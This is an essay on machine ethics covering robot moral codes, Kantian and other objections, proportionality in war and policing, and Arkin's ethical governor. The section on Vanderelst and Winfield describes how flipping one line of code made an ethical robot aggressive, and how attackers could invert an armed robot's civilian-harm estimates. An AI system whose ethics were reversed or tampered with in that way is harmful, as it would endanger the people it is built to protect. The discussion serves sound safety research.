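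The risk of misuse is a more direct reason to give a robot a code. In the film *Robot & Frank*, a retired burglar talks his robot into helping him steal, and a robot with a code might have refused. But van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that designers often cannot tell what counts as misuse. Suppose a woman who has had a few drinks needs a car to escape a violent partner, but it won't start because its breathalyser detects alcohol. Formosa and Ryan argue that a car that could take the violence into account would be better than one that just refuses to start. Poulsen would never make a breathalyser a moral agent, because it might then have to choose between two harms.

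A second example is whether a robot should fetch an elderly person a fourth glass of wine. Formosa and Ryan would usually have the robot fetch it, as a relative would, out of respect for the person's autonomy. Poulsen puts wellbeing ahead of pleasure. The Andersons would have the robot weigh its duties, and contact the doctor instead of fetching the wine if the doctor had asked to be told about heavy drinking. The philosopher Erica Neely says it depends on what the robot is for. If the person has accepted a robot to look after their health, it should probably refuse. If the robot is only a tool for grabbing things, it should bring the wine, since nobody wants such a tool to evaluate each request. Neely adds that in palliative care, where comfort is the aim, the damage to health might hardly matter.

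### Machines as better judges

In 1994 the computer scientist James Gips remarked that few people live as moral saints but that a robot could. The philosopher Eric Dietrich later proposed that humans should leave the planet to machines, which he said would be a vast improvement on us. A less drastic argument is that a robot would be impartial and consistent, and would never tire. The Andersons add that evolution has inclined people to favour themselves and their own group, while engineers can build a machine without that bias.

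Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that saying a robot reasons better morally than a person requires a standard of moral truth, and philosophers have raised serious objections to every account of how anyone could know such a standard. They add that emotions may be necessary for moral judgement, and that people who leave their moral decisions to machines may lose the ability to make them, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling.

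Formosa and Ryan answer with the example of a car that must hit either a tree, killing its occupant, or a child. A human driver would act on instinct, but a computer might have time to consider the moral reasons. They think it is better to consider those reasons before a life-and-death choice, so the computer could act better than the driver. This argument assumes nothing about ultimate moral truth. But the example supports a weaker claim than theirs, because considering reasons helps only if the reasons are good and the facts are right. A car that considers the reasons but miscounts the people in its path may do worse than a driver who brakes on instinct.

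Formosa and Ryan say that programmers can give a robot something that works like guilt, even if the robot feels nothing. They take seriously the worry that people who rely on moral machines will lose their own moral skills, particularly in care work, where people use important ones in looking after someone vulnerable. But they say people will still practise these skills with friends and family and in elections. In Poulsen and colleagues' paper, Neely compares moral machines to a calculator and says that having one hasn't stopped her from doing some arithmetic herself.

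Winfield has built some of the few robots that might count as evidence on whether robots can resolve dilemmas better than humans, and he says his experiments show that the idea is a fallacy. His robots were extremely simple, so the experiments can't show what later robots will do. There is separate evidence on the narrower question of whether armed robots could behave better than soldiers.

Some machine ethicists also want to build moral machines to learn about morality. The Andersons believe that MedEthEx derived a previously unstated principle of medical ethics from experts' judgements. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that this kind of work reveals much about how people reason, because mood, evolution and irrelevant circumstances influence human judgement. Either way, the argument supports building robots for the laboratory, which nobody in the exchange opposes.

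### No agreed ethics to program

The general objection to building in a code is that it needs an ethical theory and there is no theory that everyone accepts, so nobody should build it. Even people who favour research on moral machines disagreed about whether a robot should bring somebody wine, so it is hard to see what a programmer should write.

The philosopher Colin Allen replied in an interview in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010) that philosophers are drawn to hard cases because those test their theories, and that this hides how much people agree in practice. A utilitarian, a Kantian, a Christian and a Buddhist can all agree that it is wrong to stab the stranger in the next seat on a train. Most machines that already made harmful decisions had no means of taking the harm into account, and Allen's modest aim was to give them one.

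Formosa and Ryan make a similar point, and add that people make moral decisions all the time without universal agreement. They note broad agreement on the rules of war and the principles of medical ethics, the two fields in which engineers have come closest to building explicit agents. Rosas would rely on the law and declared human rights, and would have the robot do what the law requires when a dilemma divides people. The Andersons are stricter, and argue that people should not let a machine act alone in any domain where ethicists don't agree on what it should do.

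The Andersons' rule is useful because it makes disagreement a reason to limit the robot's job, rather than a reason to have no code, as in the objection. The rule works well in the wine example because the robot can wait while someone telephones the doctor. A car that is about to crash can't wait, so under this rule people would have to agree on how cars should crash before letting them drive themselves. Formosa and Ryan would probably find that too harmful, because they expect self-driving cars to save thousands of lives a year.

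People tend to agree on which considerations matter but not on how to weigh them. Everyone who discussed the wine example accepts that health and autonomy both matter, but they disagree about how much each counts in this case. A code of absolute rules, such as never stabbing a stranger, can therefore draw on much wider agreement than a code that has to weigh considerations against each other.

### Robots as tools

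The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in 2008 that robots should remain in the service of people ("as slaves if you will," in van Wynsberghe and Robbins's summary) and that designers should avoid making them moral agents. She reasoned that people will own robots and will therefore be responsible for their existence and abilities.

Formosa and Ryan treat this objection mainly as a worry about mistreatment, since it might be wrong to own a robot that was a moral agent. They reply that a simple explicit agent, such as a car that counts pedestrians, isn't conscious and has no claim to freedom. A full ethical agent might have such a claim, but they see this as a reason to treat it well rather than a reason not to make it, just as people still have children even though it would be wrong to enslave them. The comparison is weak because parents don't usually have children in order to sell them,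 whereas a company that made a conscious robot probably would intend to sell it. This matters little for now, since nobody has shown that any robot is conscious.

The reply also leaves out the half of the original argument that concerned responsibility. A company could try to escape blame by saying that the robot decided, even if the robot felt nothing. Formosa and Ryan address this elsewhere in their paper by proposing that regulators make owners or manufacturers liable, as the law does with dogs.

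In Poulsen et al., Fossa suggests that Bryson's objection applies only to robots that people regard as responsible agents. A robot can follow moral constraints and still be a tool. If Fossa is right, Bryson's view is compatible with most of the codes that engineers have tried. The British *Principles of Robotics* of 2011, which Bryson helped to write, treat robots as tools, and they don't prevent a manufacturer from programming a robot to stop feeding a patient who refuses food.

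### Tonkens's consistency test

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins credit the philosopher Ryan Tonkens with the argument that nobody agrees on which theory to program. In his 2009 paper, however, Tonkens argues that machine ethicists must find an ethical framework that engineers can implement and that also permits creating the machine. If the framework prohibited creating the machine, he argues, the result would not be a genuine ethical robot. A robot that followed such a framework would have to condemn its own manufacture.

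Tonkens applies the test to the ethics of Immanuel Kant. A Kantian moral agent has to be rational and free, and Kant forbids anyone to treat such a being merely as a means. White, in *Autonomous Reboot*, restates the result as a dilemma:

1. Either engineers succeed in making a robot that is rational and free, or they fail.
2. If they fail, the robot follows rules that others gave it, so it isn't a Kantian moral agent.
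3. If they succeed, they have made a being with dignity for use as a tool, which Kant's ethics forbids.
4. Either way, they have not properly made an ethical robot on Kant's terms.

Freedom causes a further problem, because a free agent can do wrong and machine ethicists want a robot that never does. Tonkens gives the example of a military robot that cannot hold its fire once it receives a sound order to shoot, and this reliability shows that the robot isn't free.

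White accepts much of this reading of Kant but argues that people are morally required to create fully autonomous machines and to give human rights to the right kinds of machine. Formosa and Ryan regard the Kantian objection as another form of the worry about slavery. They also answer the same paper's utilitarian point that the money for moral machines might do more good in hospitals or schools, noting that nobody holds other research to that standard.

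A simpler way out is to stop claiming that the robot is a Kantian agent. It can follow a rule that Kant would approve of without being free, and if it isn't free, its makers wrong nobody by using it as a tool. The philosopher Sanwoolu, who also works on Kantian ethics for machines, connects the choice of principles with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human values. In an account of this work, the University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*, Sanwoolu calls it a stretch to infer that systems are moral agents because they act like them. If that is right, engineers can borrow Kant's principles without facing the second half of Tonkens's dilemma, since a care robot can do its job without being moral in Kant's sense.

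### One changed line of code

Another concern is what happens if somebody tampers with the code. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, tested this with a version of the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups. They used two humanoid robots, 60 centimetres tall, in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena with two buttons on the floor. A red robot played a human who didn't know which button earned a reward and chose more or less at random. A blue robot played the human's assistant and knew the answer.

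The assistant ran what Vanderelst and Winfield call an ethical layer, which has three parts. The first generates five possible actions: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button. The second predicts where both robots will end up after each action. It infers the human's target button from the direction of movement and assumes the human will go to whichever button the assistant points to. The third scores each predicted outcome for the human and for the assistant, combines the scores into one value, and uses that value to choose an action. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the single line of code that calculates the value.

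| Version | What the assistant maximises | Human heads for the right button | Human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's reward | Does nothing | Points to the right button |
| Competitive | Its own reward | Goes to the button and blocks the human | Goes to the right button itself |
| Aggressive | The human's loss | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

Vanderelst and Winfield only had to put a minus sign in front of the human's score to make their ethical robot aggressive. They call this hardly surprising, because a robot needs the same knowledge of people to help them as to harm them. They describe three risks: a dishonest manufacturer might hide selfish behaviour in a robot, as Volkswagen hid its emissions; a user or technician might choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose; or hackers might change the rules in a whole fleet of self-driving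 cars. They suggest encrypting the rules, or having the robot check them against a secure server, but they expect a determined attacker to steal the keys. They seriously doubt that anybody should put ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots. Winfield wrote in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, 2018) that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

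One reply is that hackers can attack any robot. Vanderelst and Winfield accept this, but think that explicit ethics makes the attack much easier because a few rules then govern the robot's behaviour. They didn't test this, since they never tried to corrupt a robot without an ethical layer. An ordinary self-driving car also predicts where pedestrians will walk so that it can avoid them, and an attacker might be able to make it steer towards them instead. The danger seems to come from the robot's ability to predict what will hurt people, and a robot designed only to be safe often needs that ability too.

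Later robots with written constitutions are harder to reverse in one way. When Google DeepMind's researchers told a model to swap good and bad, a long list of specific rules still kept most of its answers in line with human judgement. However, the prompt in that test left the constitution unchanged and told the model to obey it. An attacker who could rewrite the constitution could still reverse the robot's ethics, as Vanderelst and Winfield did with theirs, and would have one more thing to alter besides the code.

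### When the robot may use force

For a care robot in an old man's flat, safety covers most of what the man's family wants, and fixed rules can cover many of the exceptions. A patrol robot that can see a rocket launcher next to a taxi with four people inside can't be safe in the same sense, because its job is to destroy things and sometimes to kill. Its makers can try to keep it from hurting civilians, but somebody has to weigh the lives of the people in the taxi against what the launcher may do. In a town at war, one person's safety constantly competes with another's, which happens only occasionally in the flat. The claim that "safe" covers everything meant by "moral" is therefore much weaker for an armed robot.

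The robot need not do the weighing itself. The argument that people can decline to give a machine a moral role is stronger when the machine is a weapon. Formosa and Ryan would let a car decide for itself because there is no time to ask anyone and such cars may save many lives. There is also no time to ask when a ship's gun faces an incoming missile. But there is often time to call an officer before attacking a parked launcher, unless it is about to fire or the enemy has jammed the radio. Formosa and Ryan name autonomous weapons as a case where people may want to keep a human in the decision, and they accept that concerns about such weapons may justify an outright ban.

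Restricting the setting is also easier for some weapons than for care robots. A navy can confine an automatic gun to the open sea, but a care robot has to be near people to be useful, and so does a robot that patrols a town.

The argument from misuse is stronger for the armed robot than for the care robot. A care robot that refuses to fetch the wine overrides the man's choice about his own life, whereas a patrol robot that refuses to fire on the taxi when there is no launcher nearby overrides an order that nobody had the right to give. A refusal can still get people killed, for instance if the robot mistakes a real launcher for a lorry and leaves its own side exposed. That risk may also make soldiers who depend on the robot trust it less. Drawing on work by Heather Roff and David Danks, Formosa and Ryan note that a simple bomb is easy to predict, whereas a weapon with ethical constraints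 might not explode if it detects a child.

Most states accept the law of war, which partly makes up for the lack of an agreed ethics, but they agree most firmly on flat rules, such as never aiming at civilians. Proportionality requires weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Two officers who accept the same law may disagree about whether a particular strike is proportionate, much as machine ethicists have disagreed about other cases. By the Andersons' standard, a robot could refuse a plainly unlawful shot by itself, but people would have to decide whether a disputed strike was proportionate.

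Additional Protocol I already requires something like Tonkens's test for weapons, since states must review whether a new weapon is legal. A robot could be programmed with the law of war and still be an illegal weapon, for example because its users can't limit its effects in a crowded town. A state can't avoid this review by describing its weapon differently, whereas an engineer who builds a care robot on Kant's principles can avoid Tonkens's test by no longer claiming that the robot is a Kantian agent.

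The risk of tampering is the objection that strengthens most when a robot is armed. Someone who hacks a care robot still has to find a way to hurt people with it, but the patrol robot already carries a missile. If its code estimates civilian harm to keep it below a limit, an attacker could use those estimates to find crowds, or reverse one comparison so that the robot prefers shots above the limit. Armies will also want to change the limit between missions, but Vanderelst and Winfield advise against adjustable settings. Leaving the code out doesn't solve the problem, because a robot that doesn't estimate civilian harm will fire at the launcher without considering the taxi.

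As one safeguard, Vanderelst and Winfield propose that a robot that fails to authenticate its ethical rules should switch them off and carry on without them. That may be acceptable for a robot assisting in a shell game, but an armed robot that can't verify its code should lock its weapon and call a person.

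## What proportionality in the use of force requires

Anyone deciding whether to fire has to judge whether the harm would be excessive. To do that, they need to know whose harm counts and what kind of good can outweigh it. Both answers depend on whether the force is used in a war, an arrest or a private fight.

### Harm to attackers and harm to bystanders

In *Proportionate Defense*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan divides proportionality according to who suffers the harm. A person is liable to harm if he has forfeited his right against it, for example by threatening somebody without justification. But he is liable only up to a limit. If killing a man is the only way to stop him from giving you a vicious pinch, you have to put up with the pinch, because pinching doesn't make him liable to death. Force that exceeds an attacker's liability is disproportionate in the *narrow* sense. An attacker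 can still be liable to more harm than he threatens. McMahan thinks someone about to torture another person can be liable to death if nothing less will stop him, even though death is the greater harm.

*Wide* proportionality covers harm to people who are not liable to it, such as the passengers in the taxi. They have forfeited no rights, so harming them requires a lesser-evil justification, which means the harm must be necessary to prevent a substantially greater harm to other people who are not liable. Killing four passengers to save five other people would probably fail this test. McMahan allows one possible exception, for someone protecting a person as close as their own child.

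According to McMahan, an act that is disproportionate in the wide sense is always wrong, but one that is disproportionate in the narrow sense may not be. Suppose a lorry driver skipped a brake check and is now rolling towards a crowd. His carelessness might make him liable to a broken leg but not to death. If killing him is the only way to stop the lorry, the harm beyond the broken leg needs a lesser-evil justification, and saving the crowd may well provide one.

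Military ethicists often justify the deaths of bystanders by the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing a death intentionally is worse than causing it as a foreseen side effect. *Proportionality, Double Effects, and the Innocent Bystander Problem in War* (Trumbull, 2023) argues that this doctrine cannot justify foreseeable harm to innocent civilians, because people lose their right to life only by doing something morally relevant. McMahan can agree that these civilians keep their right and answer that a great enough good overrides it. But many attacks that the law permits may not meet this condition. They gain a little ground or destroy a vehicle, and it is often unclear whether they prevent a substantially greater harm to anyone innocent.

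### Whose harm counts in each setting

| Setting | Whose harm counts | What can justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Going to war | Everyone's, including that of the country's own soldiers | The goods in the war's just causes, such as stopping an invasion |
| A single attack in war | Civilians', under the legal rule | The concrete and direct military advantage that the attackers anticipate |
| Police force | The suspect's and bystanders' | The danger that the suspect poses |
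| Private self-defence | The attacker's and bystanders' | The harm that the attacker threatens |

In *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, Thomas Hurka argues that every kind of harm counts against going to war, including economic damage and the suffering of the soldiers who fight, but only the goods in the war's just causes count in its favour. A war might lift the world out of a recession, as the Second World War ended the depression of the 1930s, but this can't help to justify killing anyone. NATO had a just cause for war when the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, but most people think that fighting would have been horribly wrong because it risked a global nuclear war. In *Just War Theory and the Russia-Ukraine War*, McMahan similarly concludes that the risk of nuclear escalation may make it impermissible for Ukraine to achieve all of its just goals.

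The legal rule for a single attack counts harm to civilians but not to enemy soldiers. McMahan thinks it is a moral mistake to count only bystanders in war and only attackers in self-defence, because the limits on harming attackers (narrow proportionality) and bystanders (wide proportionality) apply in both. Hurka argues that capturing a hill has no value in itself, so it can justify killing civilians only because of what it leads to. He concludes that soldiers who fight without a just cause can never satisfy proportionality morally. He still thinks it is probably best that the law applies the same rules to both sides, because both often believe they are in the right. A robot could therefore follow the legal rule perfectly and still be killing people for an aggressor.

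The police have to respect both limits. An officer who shoots a fleeing shoplifter in an empty street uses force that is disproportionate in the narrow sense. If an officer fires into a crowd to stop an armed robber, the force may be proportionate with respect to the robber but disproportionate in the wide sense.

In private self-defence, a person may kill any number of attackers if that is the only way to save her life, so the narrow limit applies to each attacker separately. The number of bystanders killed does matter, however. Hurka imagines a father who can save his daughter only by throwing a grenade that will kill her attacker and an innocent bystander. He thinks the father may throw it, and might even be allowed to kill more than one bystander. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thinks people may not kill a bystander even to save themselves.

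### One launcher and four broken rules

Proportionality is easy to confuse with the other rules on force. In *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, McMahan finds this confusion in legal writing, including a Red Cross commentary on landmines that treats "unnecessary" suffering and "disproportionate" effects as the same thing.

Suppose an enemy soldier is about to fire a rocket launcher at a barracks where a hundred soldiers are asleep. A robot has checked that the street around him is empty, and a small missile is the least harmful way to stop him. The robot may lawfully fire the missile. The case could be changed in four ways, each of which would make firing break a different rule.

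*Distinction.* The launcher is in a bunker that the missile cannot penetrate. The robot fires instead at the soldier's brother, a civilian standing alone in a field, because only his death will make the soldier give up. His death saves a hundred people, but the robot has aimed at a civilian.

The robot has two weapons, and either will certainly stop the soldier. One will cause an injury from which he soon recovers, and the other will leave him in pain for life. If the robot uses the more harmful one, it breaks the rule of necessity, because the other weapon would have worked just as well. McMahan, who invented a very similar case, points out that this isn't disproportionate, because lifelong pain for one attacker isn't excessive when it saves so many.

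A robot must also take feasible precautions before it fires. If it fires at three in the morning, when the street is nearly always empty, the expected harm to civilians is small, and no gentler weapon would work. But if it fires without looking behind the launcher, when looking would have taken two seconds and it had a minute to spare, it has skipped a feasible check, even if nobody is there and only the soldier dies.

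The launcher is broken, and the enemy wants it only for spare parts. Four people are trapped in a stalled taxi beside it. The robot has checked all this, has no smaller weapon, and can't wait because the enemy is about to tow the launcher into a tunnel, so it fires. The launcher is a lawful target, but the attack is disproportionate because it kills four people only to deprive the enemy of spare parts.

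According to McMahan, necessity compares an act with other ways of achieving the same aim, while proportionality compares it with doing nothing about the threat. You can replace unnecessary force with a gentler means, but if the only force that would work is disproportionate, you have to accept the harm you were trying to prevent. A robot would need different software for the two tests. To satisfy necessity, it would search through its weapons, angles and firing times for the least harmful plan that works. It would then have to check whether that plan is proportionate, because even the least harmful plan may do too much harm.

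Precautions and necessity can overlap. If the taxi is about to drive off, firing now instead of waiting a minute fails to take precautions and, on McMahan's definition, also causes unnecessary harm.

### "Excessive" and "clearly excessive"

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I prohibits an attack if the deaths, injuries and property damage that civilians can be "expected" to suffer from it would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States had not ratified the Protocol when Hurka wrote in 2005, but he notes that the US Army's field manual contained a very similar rule. The philosopher Maciek Zając (2023) points out that the Red Cross's compilation of customary law has practically the same wording.

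The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, is more permissive than the Protocol. It makes an attack a crime only if the harm would be "clearly excessive" compared with the "overall" military advantage. An attack can therefore break the Protocol without making the commander a war criminal. A robot designed only to protect its commander from prosecution might carry out unlawful attacks.

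The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that the test depends on what the attackers could foresee. An attack remains lawful if a taxi unexpectedly turns into the street after the missile is launched. But a commander who orders a strike that he expects to kill four people, just to destroy some spare parts, breaks the rule even if the missile fails to explode. To judge whether a robot respected proportionality, investigators therefore need a record of what its software predicted and what its operators knew, as well as a count of the dead.

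Under the Protocol, attackers may also have to cancel or suspend an attack already in progress. This matters for a weapon that loiters for hours, because civilians may arrive after the commander has approved the attack.

### Estimating the harm

Lawyers usually split a proportionality judgement into three steps: estimating collateral damage, assessing the military advantage, and deciding whether the damage is excessive. Zając argues that different people can do different steps, and that software could competently estimate the damage, but people would have to do the other two steps.

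A collateral damage estimate predicts what a particular weapon will do to civilians at a particular place and time. For example, an analyst might estimate whether a 2,000-pound bomb on a bridge will bring down the block of flats next to it. This is a factual question, mostly of physics. Armies already use software to help answer it, and Zając reports that even sceptics about autonomous weapons accept that machines could make basic estimates.

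Delayed effects make the estimate harder. Zając imagines that the strike on the bridge also damages a power station and cuts off a city's electricity for a few days. Some people then die of treatable illnesses because their phones are dead and they can't call an ambulance. He insists that these deaths count morally, though some lawyers may disagree that they count legally. He suggests storing the locations of power stations, hospitals and similar sites in the weapon's memory, with restrictions on attacking near them. That would prevent many of these deaths, but a commander still wouldn't know how many people a power cut would kill, and she needs to know that if a vital target stands next to the power station.

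Judging proportionality also requires deciding which deaths to count. According to Hurka, the bombing of Iraq in the Gulf War killed around 2,000 civilians at first, and many more died from its after-effects, especially the damage to water filtration plants. The Iraqi government could have prevented some of the later deaths by making repairs more quickly. Hurka asks whether the attackers should count all of these deaths or only those that would have happened even if the government had done its duty. The same problem arises with human shields. Someone who volunteers to stand in front of a launcher arguably takes on some responsibility for her own death, but people disagree about civilians whom the enemy puts there by force, and Hurka leaves the question open.

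How many people will die is therefore a factual question, but deciding whether each death counts in full requires a value judgment. Programmers have to make that judgment, and if they leave out the people who die in the power cut, they give those deaths a weight of zero.

### Assessing the military advantage

The advantage must be "concrete and direct", which rules out vague hopes such as generally weakening the enemy's economy. The Red Cross's commentary on the Protocol limits the advantage to gaining ground and destroying or weakening enemy forces.

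The military advantage of an attack depends on the attacker's plans. In Zając's example, destroying a single tank usually gains little, but it gains a great deal if the tank blocks the road for a major offensive. If the commander had chosen another road, destroying the same tank would have gained much less. Some lawyers conclude that the advantage is whatever the commander thinks it is. Zając replies that the standard should be what a reasonable commander would think, because commanders can be plainly wrong, for instance if they become attached to a useless position.

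Soldiers' knowledge of the plan depends on their rank. A general may know what the road is for. A platoon leader is more likely to reason that the tank will kill him if he doesn't destroy it, or that it's worth spending an $80,000 missile to destroy a tank worth several million. The patrol robot will know even less about why the launcher matters unless somebody gives it the plan.

This step involves both a factual question, whether the missile will destroy the launcher, and a military judgement about how much its destruction would help. The result can rarely be expressed as a number. An analyst may be able to say that an attack will kill between two and six civilians, but a commander can seldom say how many lives it will save.

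### Comparing things that have no common unit

The last step requires a value judgment, and philosophers find it the hardest. Lives and military advantage have no common unit, so nobody can subtract one from the other. Different kinds of civilian harm are also hard to compare. Zając asks whether it is better to maim five people than to kill one, and how many lives it would be worth losing to save the cathedral of Notre-Dame. Some people might say one or ten, but a thousand seems clearly too many. He adds that we would doubt the sanity of anyone who said that making seven families homeless to save a life was acceptable but making eight homeless was not.

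The word "excessive" is also vague, and it would stay vague even if everyone measured both harm and advantage in lives. Killing a hundred people to save two would be excessive, but reasonable people could still disagree about killing three. The legal scholar J. D. Wright has proposed classing both the harm and the advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial, which gives nine combinations. Harm is clearly excessive when it is substantial and the advantage is marginal, and clearly not excessive in the opposite case. Zając objects that this only replaces one vague word with others, such as "moderate". The classification can still help two officers who disagree about a strike find out whether they disagree about the harm or about the advantage.

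The person who judges whether an attack is proportionate usually wants it to succeed. Zając cites evidence that commanders overestimate the advantage of the moves they prefer and value their own troops above enemy civilians. A vague rule makes it easy for them to do so. The officers who choose a robot's settings also have comrades to favour, even though the robot itself does not.

### Hurka's trade between soldiers and civilians

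Comparing lives with lives should be easier, since the unit is the same, but Hurka doesn't weigh all lives equally. He thinks a country may kill virtually any number of enemy soldiers to save one of its own soldiers or civilians. He thinks it may also give its own civilians somewhat more weight than enemy civilians, but the difference should be smaller than when it distributes benefits such as poverty relief.

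The hardest comparison is between a country's own soldiers and enemy civilians. The soldiers are fellow citizens, which favours protecting them, but soldiers' deaths are an expected part of war, and volunteers have accepted that risk. Hurka can't find a deeper value that settles how much each consideration weighs, so he treats them as about equal and concludes that a country should give one of its soldiers' lives roughly the same weight as one enemy civilian's life. Killing 101 civilians to save 100 soldiers isn't necessarily wrong, because nobody can be that precise, but killing significantly more civilians than the soldiers saved is wrong.

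Zając applies this to a real case. An American captain, under fire with two wounded men, fired missiles at a building he knew contained a mother and her child. He had already tried other ways to get the occupants out. If the wounded men would otherwise have died, he sacrificed two civilians to save two soldiers, which Hurka's rule allows. If the building had contained two mothers with two children each, he would have had to hold his fire or try something more dangerous to himself.

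Hurka also uses the rule to criticise NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999. Its pilots flew above 15,000 feet to avoid anti-aircraft fire, which made them less accurate. In one attack they mistook a refugee convoy for Serb forces and killed 70 to 75 people. Hurka doubts that NATO would have lost more lives by occasionally flying lower than it would have saved among civilians.

The rule is rough, but it forbids some attacks that the word "excessive" alone might seem to permit. However, it works only when someone can estimate how many soldiers an attack will save. A commander can make a reasonable guess if the launcher is about to hit the barracks, but probably not if it is parked with its engine off.

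Many people reject equal weighting and think that a state may, or even must, put its own soldiers' safety ahead of avoiding harm to enemy civilians. McMahan suggests it would be more coherent to say that soldiers themselves may give some priority to their own lives. That permission seems to belong to the person in danger, so an army couldn't claim it for a robot. Hurka's rule has a similar result, since an army that loses a robot loses money and perhaps some military advantage, but not a soldier's life. But he accepts that an army need not spend billions to save a few enemy civilians, so the robot's price still carries some weight.

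*Do Soldiers' Lives Matter?* (2012) describes a choice between an air strike that would kill more civilians and a ground operation that would kill fewer civilians but more of the attacker's soldiers. An army that can send robots instead of soldiers on the ground operation has a much weaker excuse for choosing the air strike.

### Haque's rule for doubtful attacks

If many cases are unclear, the rule for unclear cases matters. Zając reports that the law as it stands permits an attack whose proportionality is in doubt. He cites the lawyer Yoram Dinstein, who reads "excessive" as covering only harm whose disproportion is beyond doubt. On that reading, "excessive" in the Protocol means nearly the same as "clearly excessive" in the Rome Statute. The Red Cross's commentary instead puts the interests of civilians first where there is reason to hesitate.

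Zając links the permissive reading to the presumption of innocence. That presumption gives a court good reason to acquit a commander when it can't tell whether his attack was excessive, but it doesn't give him good reason to launch the attack when he can't tell either.

The philosopher Adil Haque therefore reverses the burden of proof. Zając quotes him as holding that harming civilians "is wrong unless it is proportionate", so soldiers should not carry out an attack unless it is clearly proportionate. Haque's rule and the permissive reading both forbid the attack in the spare-parts case. If the launcher works but might not be used for a week, officers might disagree about whether destroying it justifies four deaths, and then only Haque's rule forbids the attack.

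Haque's rule would prevent some doubtful attacks that are in fact justified, and soldiers may die as a result. It still seems the better rule for a robot acting alone. A human officer in doubt can think again or ask a colleague, whereas a robot with a permissive rule would be allowed to fire whenever its makers' guidance didn't cover the case. Every robot running the same software could also make the same mistake.

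### What a computer can do without a common unit

Without a common unit, there can be no exact ratio, such as 1.7 civilians per launcher, but some cases can still be clear. Hurka calls it a fallacy to infer that something can't be measured at all because it can't be measured precisely.

If people judge that killing four civilians to destroy an idle launcher would be excessive, then killing six to destroy the same launcher would also be excessive, and so would killing four to destroy something less useful. More generally, if an attack is excessive, so is any other that does at least as much harm for no more advantage. If an attack is acceptable, so is any other that does no more harm for at least as much advantage. A computer can apply both rules by comparing harms with harms and advantages with advantages, without converting either into the other.

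With enough human judgements, the computer could classify many new attacks as excessive or acceptable, but others would remain undecided. For example, the judgement about four civilians and an idle launcher doesn't determine whether killing two would be acceptable. Engineers could program the robot to hold its fire in undecided cases, as Haque's rule requires, or to refer them to a person.

The ranking can be difficult too. Six deaths are worse than four, but a computer can't rank five maimed people against one dead person unless somebody has specified how. A cautious program would rank one harm above another only if the first was at least as bad in every respect, which would leave more cases undecided. The program's ranking of advantages would also go out of date whenever the commander changed the plan.

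In all of this, people rather than the computer would have supplied the original judgements of what is excessive. Zając argues that software without a human level of general understanding can't judge excessiveness, because doing so takes a detailed grasp of the social and ethical setting. He thinks the people who program and command the weapon should make that judgement in advance.

### Whether robots make going to war look proportionate

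Even if robots respect proportionality in every attack, having them may affect a state's decision to go to war. The deaths of a state's own soldiers are among the harms that count against a war, and an army of robots removes most of those deaths. The philosopher Keith Abney worries that robots will make war "less terrible and therefore more tempting".

Roff (2015), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus ad Bellum Proportionality*, goes further and argues that even a defensive war against an unjust aggressor would be disproportionate if the defender planned to fight it with autonomous weapons. She imagines a state that is under threat and can either surrender or send only robots. Sending the robots looks like an easy choice, because none of its soldiers will die. Roff objects that this treats the war as if it had only one round. The enemy will react, the robots may fail, and the state may then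 have to send people after all. It therefore has to add up the benefits (*b*) and harms (*h*) of every round:

*P* = (*b*₁ − *h*₁) + (*b*₂ − *h*₂) + …

The war is proportionate only if *P* is at least zero. Roff expects the harms in later rounds to be too great, for two reasons. The enemy will see the use of robots as cowardly and disrespectful, and the resulting hatred will make it harder to negotiate peace. Other states will also build such weapons, and the arms race will make further wars more likely.

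Roff discusses the objection that it seems perverse to make a state risk its soldiers' lives when it could defend itself without doing so. She replies that the war seems harmless to the state only because the state hasn't counted the later rounds. That is a good reason to count them, but it doesn't show that they will go badly. Roff admits that her argument is conjectural. Much of her evidence about hatred comes from American drone strikes against al-Qaeda and its affiliates in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. People whose country had invaded its neighbour might react differently to the neighbour's robots. Her formula also subtracts harms from benefits, which requires measuring both in a common unit, and nobody has one.

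Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, respond to the worry that autonomous weapons will lead to more wars by making war look proportionate. They argue that nobody can reliably calculate how weapons in one war will affect a series of later wars that may never happen. They also say that people on both sides of the debate confuse proportionality with precision. Precision is a property of a weapon, such as a missile's blast radius, while a war's proportionality depends on its aims and all the harm it causes. They further argue that new weapons change what war is, as nuclear weapons did, so comparing the number of wars before and after autonomous weapons may be misleading. They conclude that the principles for going to war are the wrong tool for assessing these weapons, not that the weapons are acceptable.

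Their point about uncertainty counts against both Roff's blanket conclusion and any government's claim that its robot war will do little harm. Their point about the changing nature of war is less convincing, since a civilian's death counts the same whether a robot or a bomber causes it.

Roff and Abney also make different claims. If robots reduce the total harm of a defensive war, then some wars that would have been disproportionate become proportionate, and a government that fights one has made no mistake. Abney worries about governments that notice the soldiers they save but overlook the harm to everyone else. Such a government could misjudge the war as a whole even if its robots never made an excessive attack.

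## Arkin's ethical governor and its proportionality algorithm

A computer can classify some attacks as excessive or acceptable if people first give it enough judgements to generalise from. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor was an early attempt to build this ability into an armed robot. Arkin built the prototype at Georgia Tech with his students Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, and it was running in simulation by 2009. His aim, according to his final report to the US Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), was to embed an ethical code in a robot's controller so that it would follow the laws of war and its rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when it may or must fire. The Army paid $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM, far less than Arkin had received for any earlier defence project.

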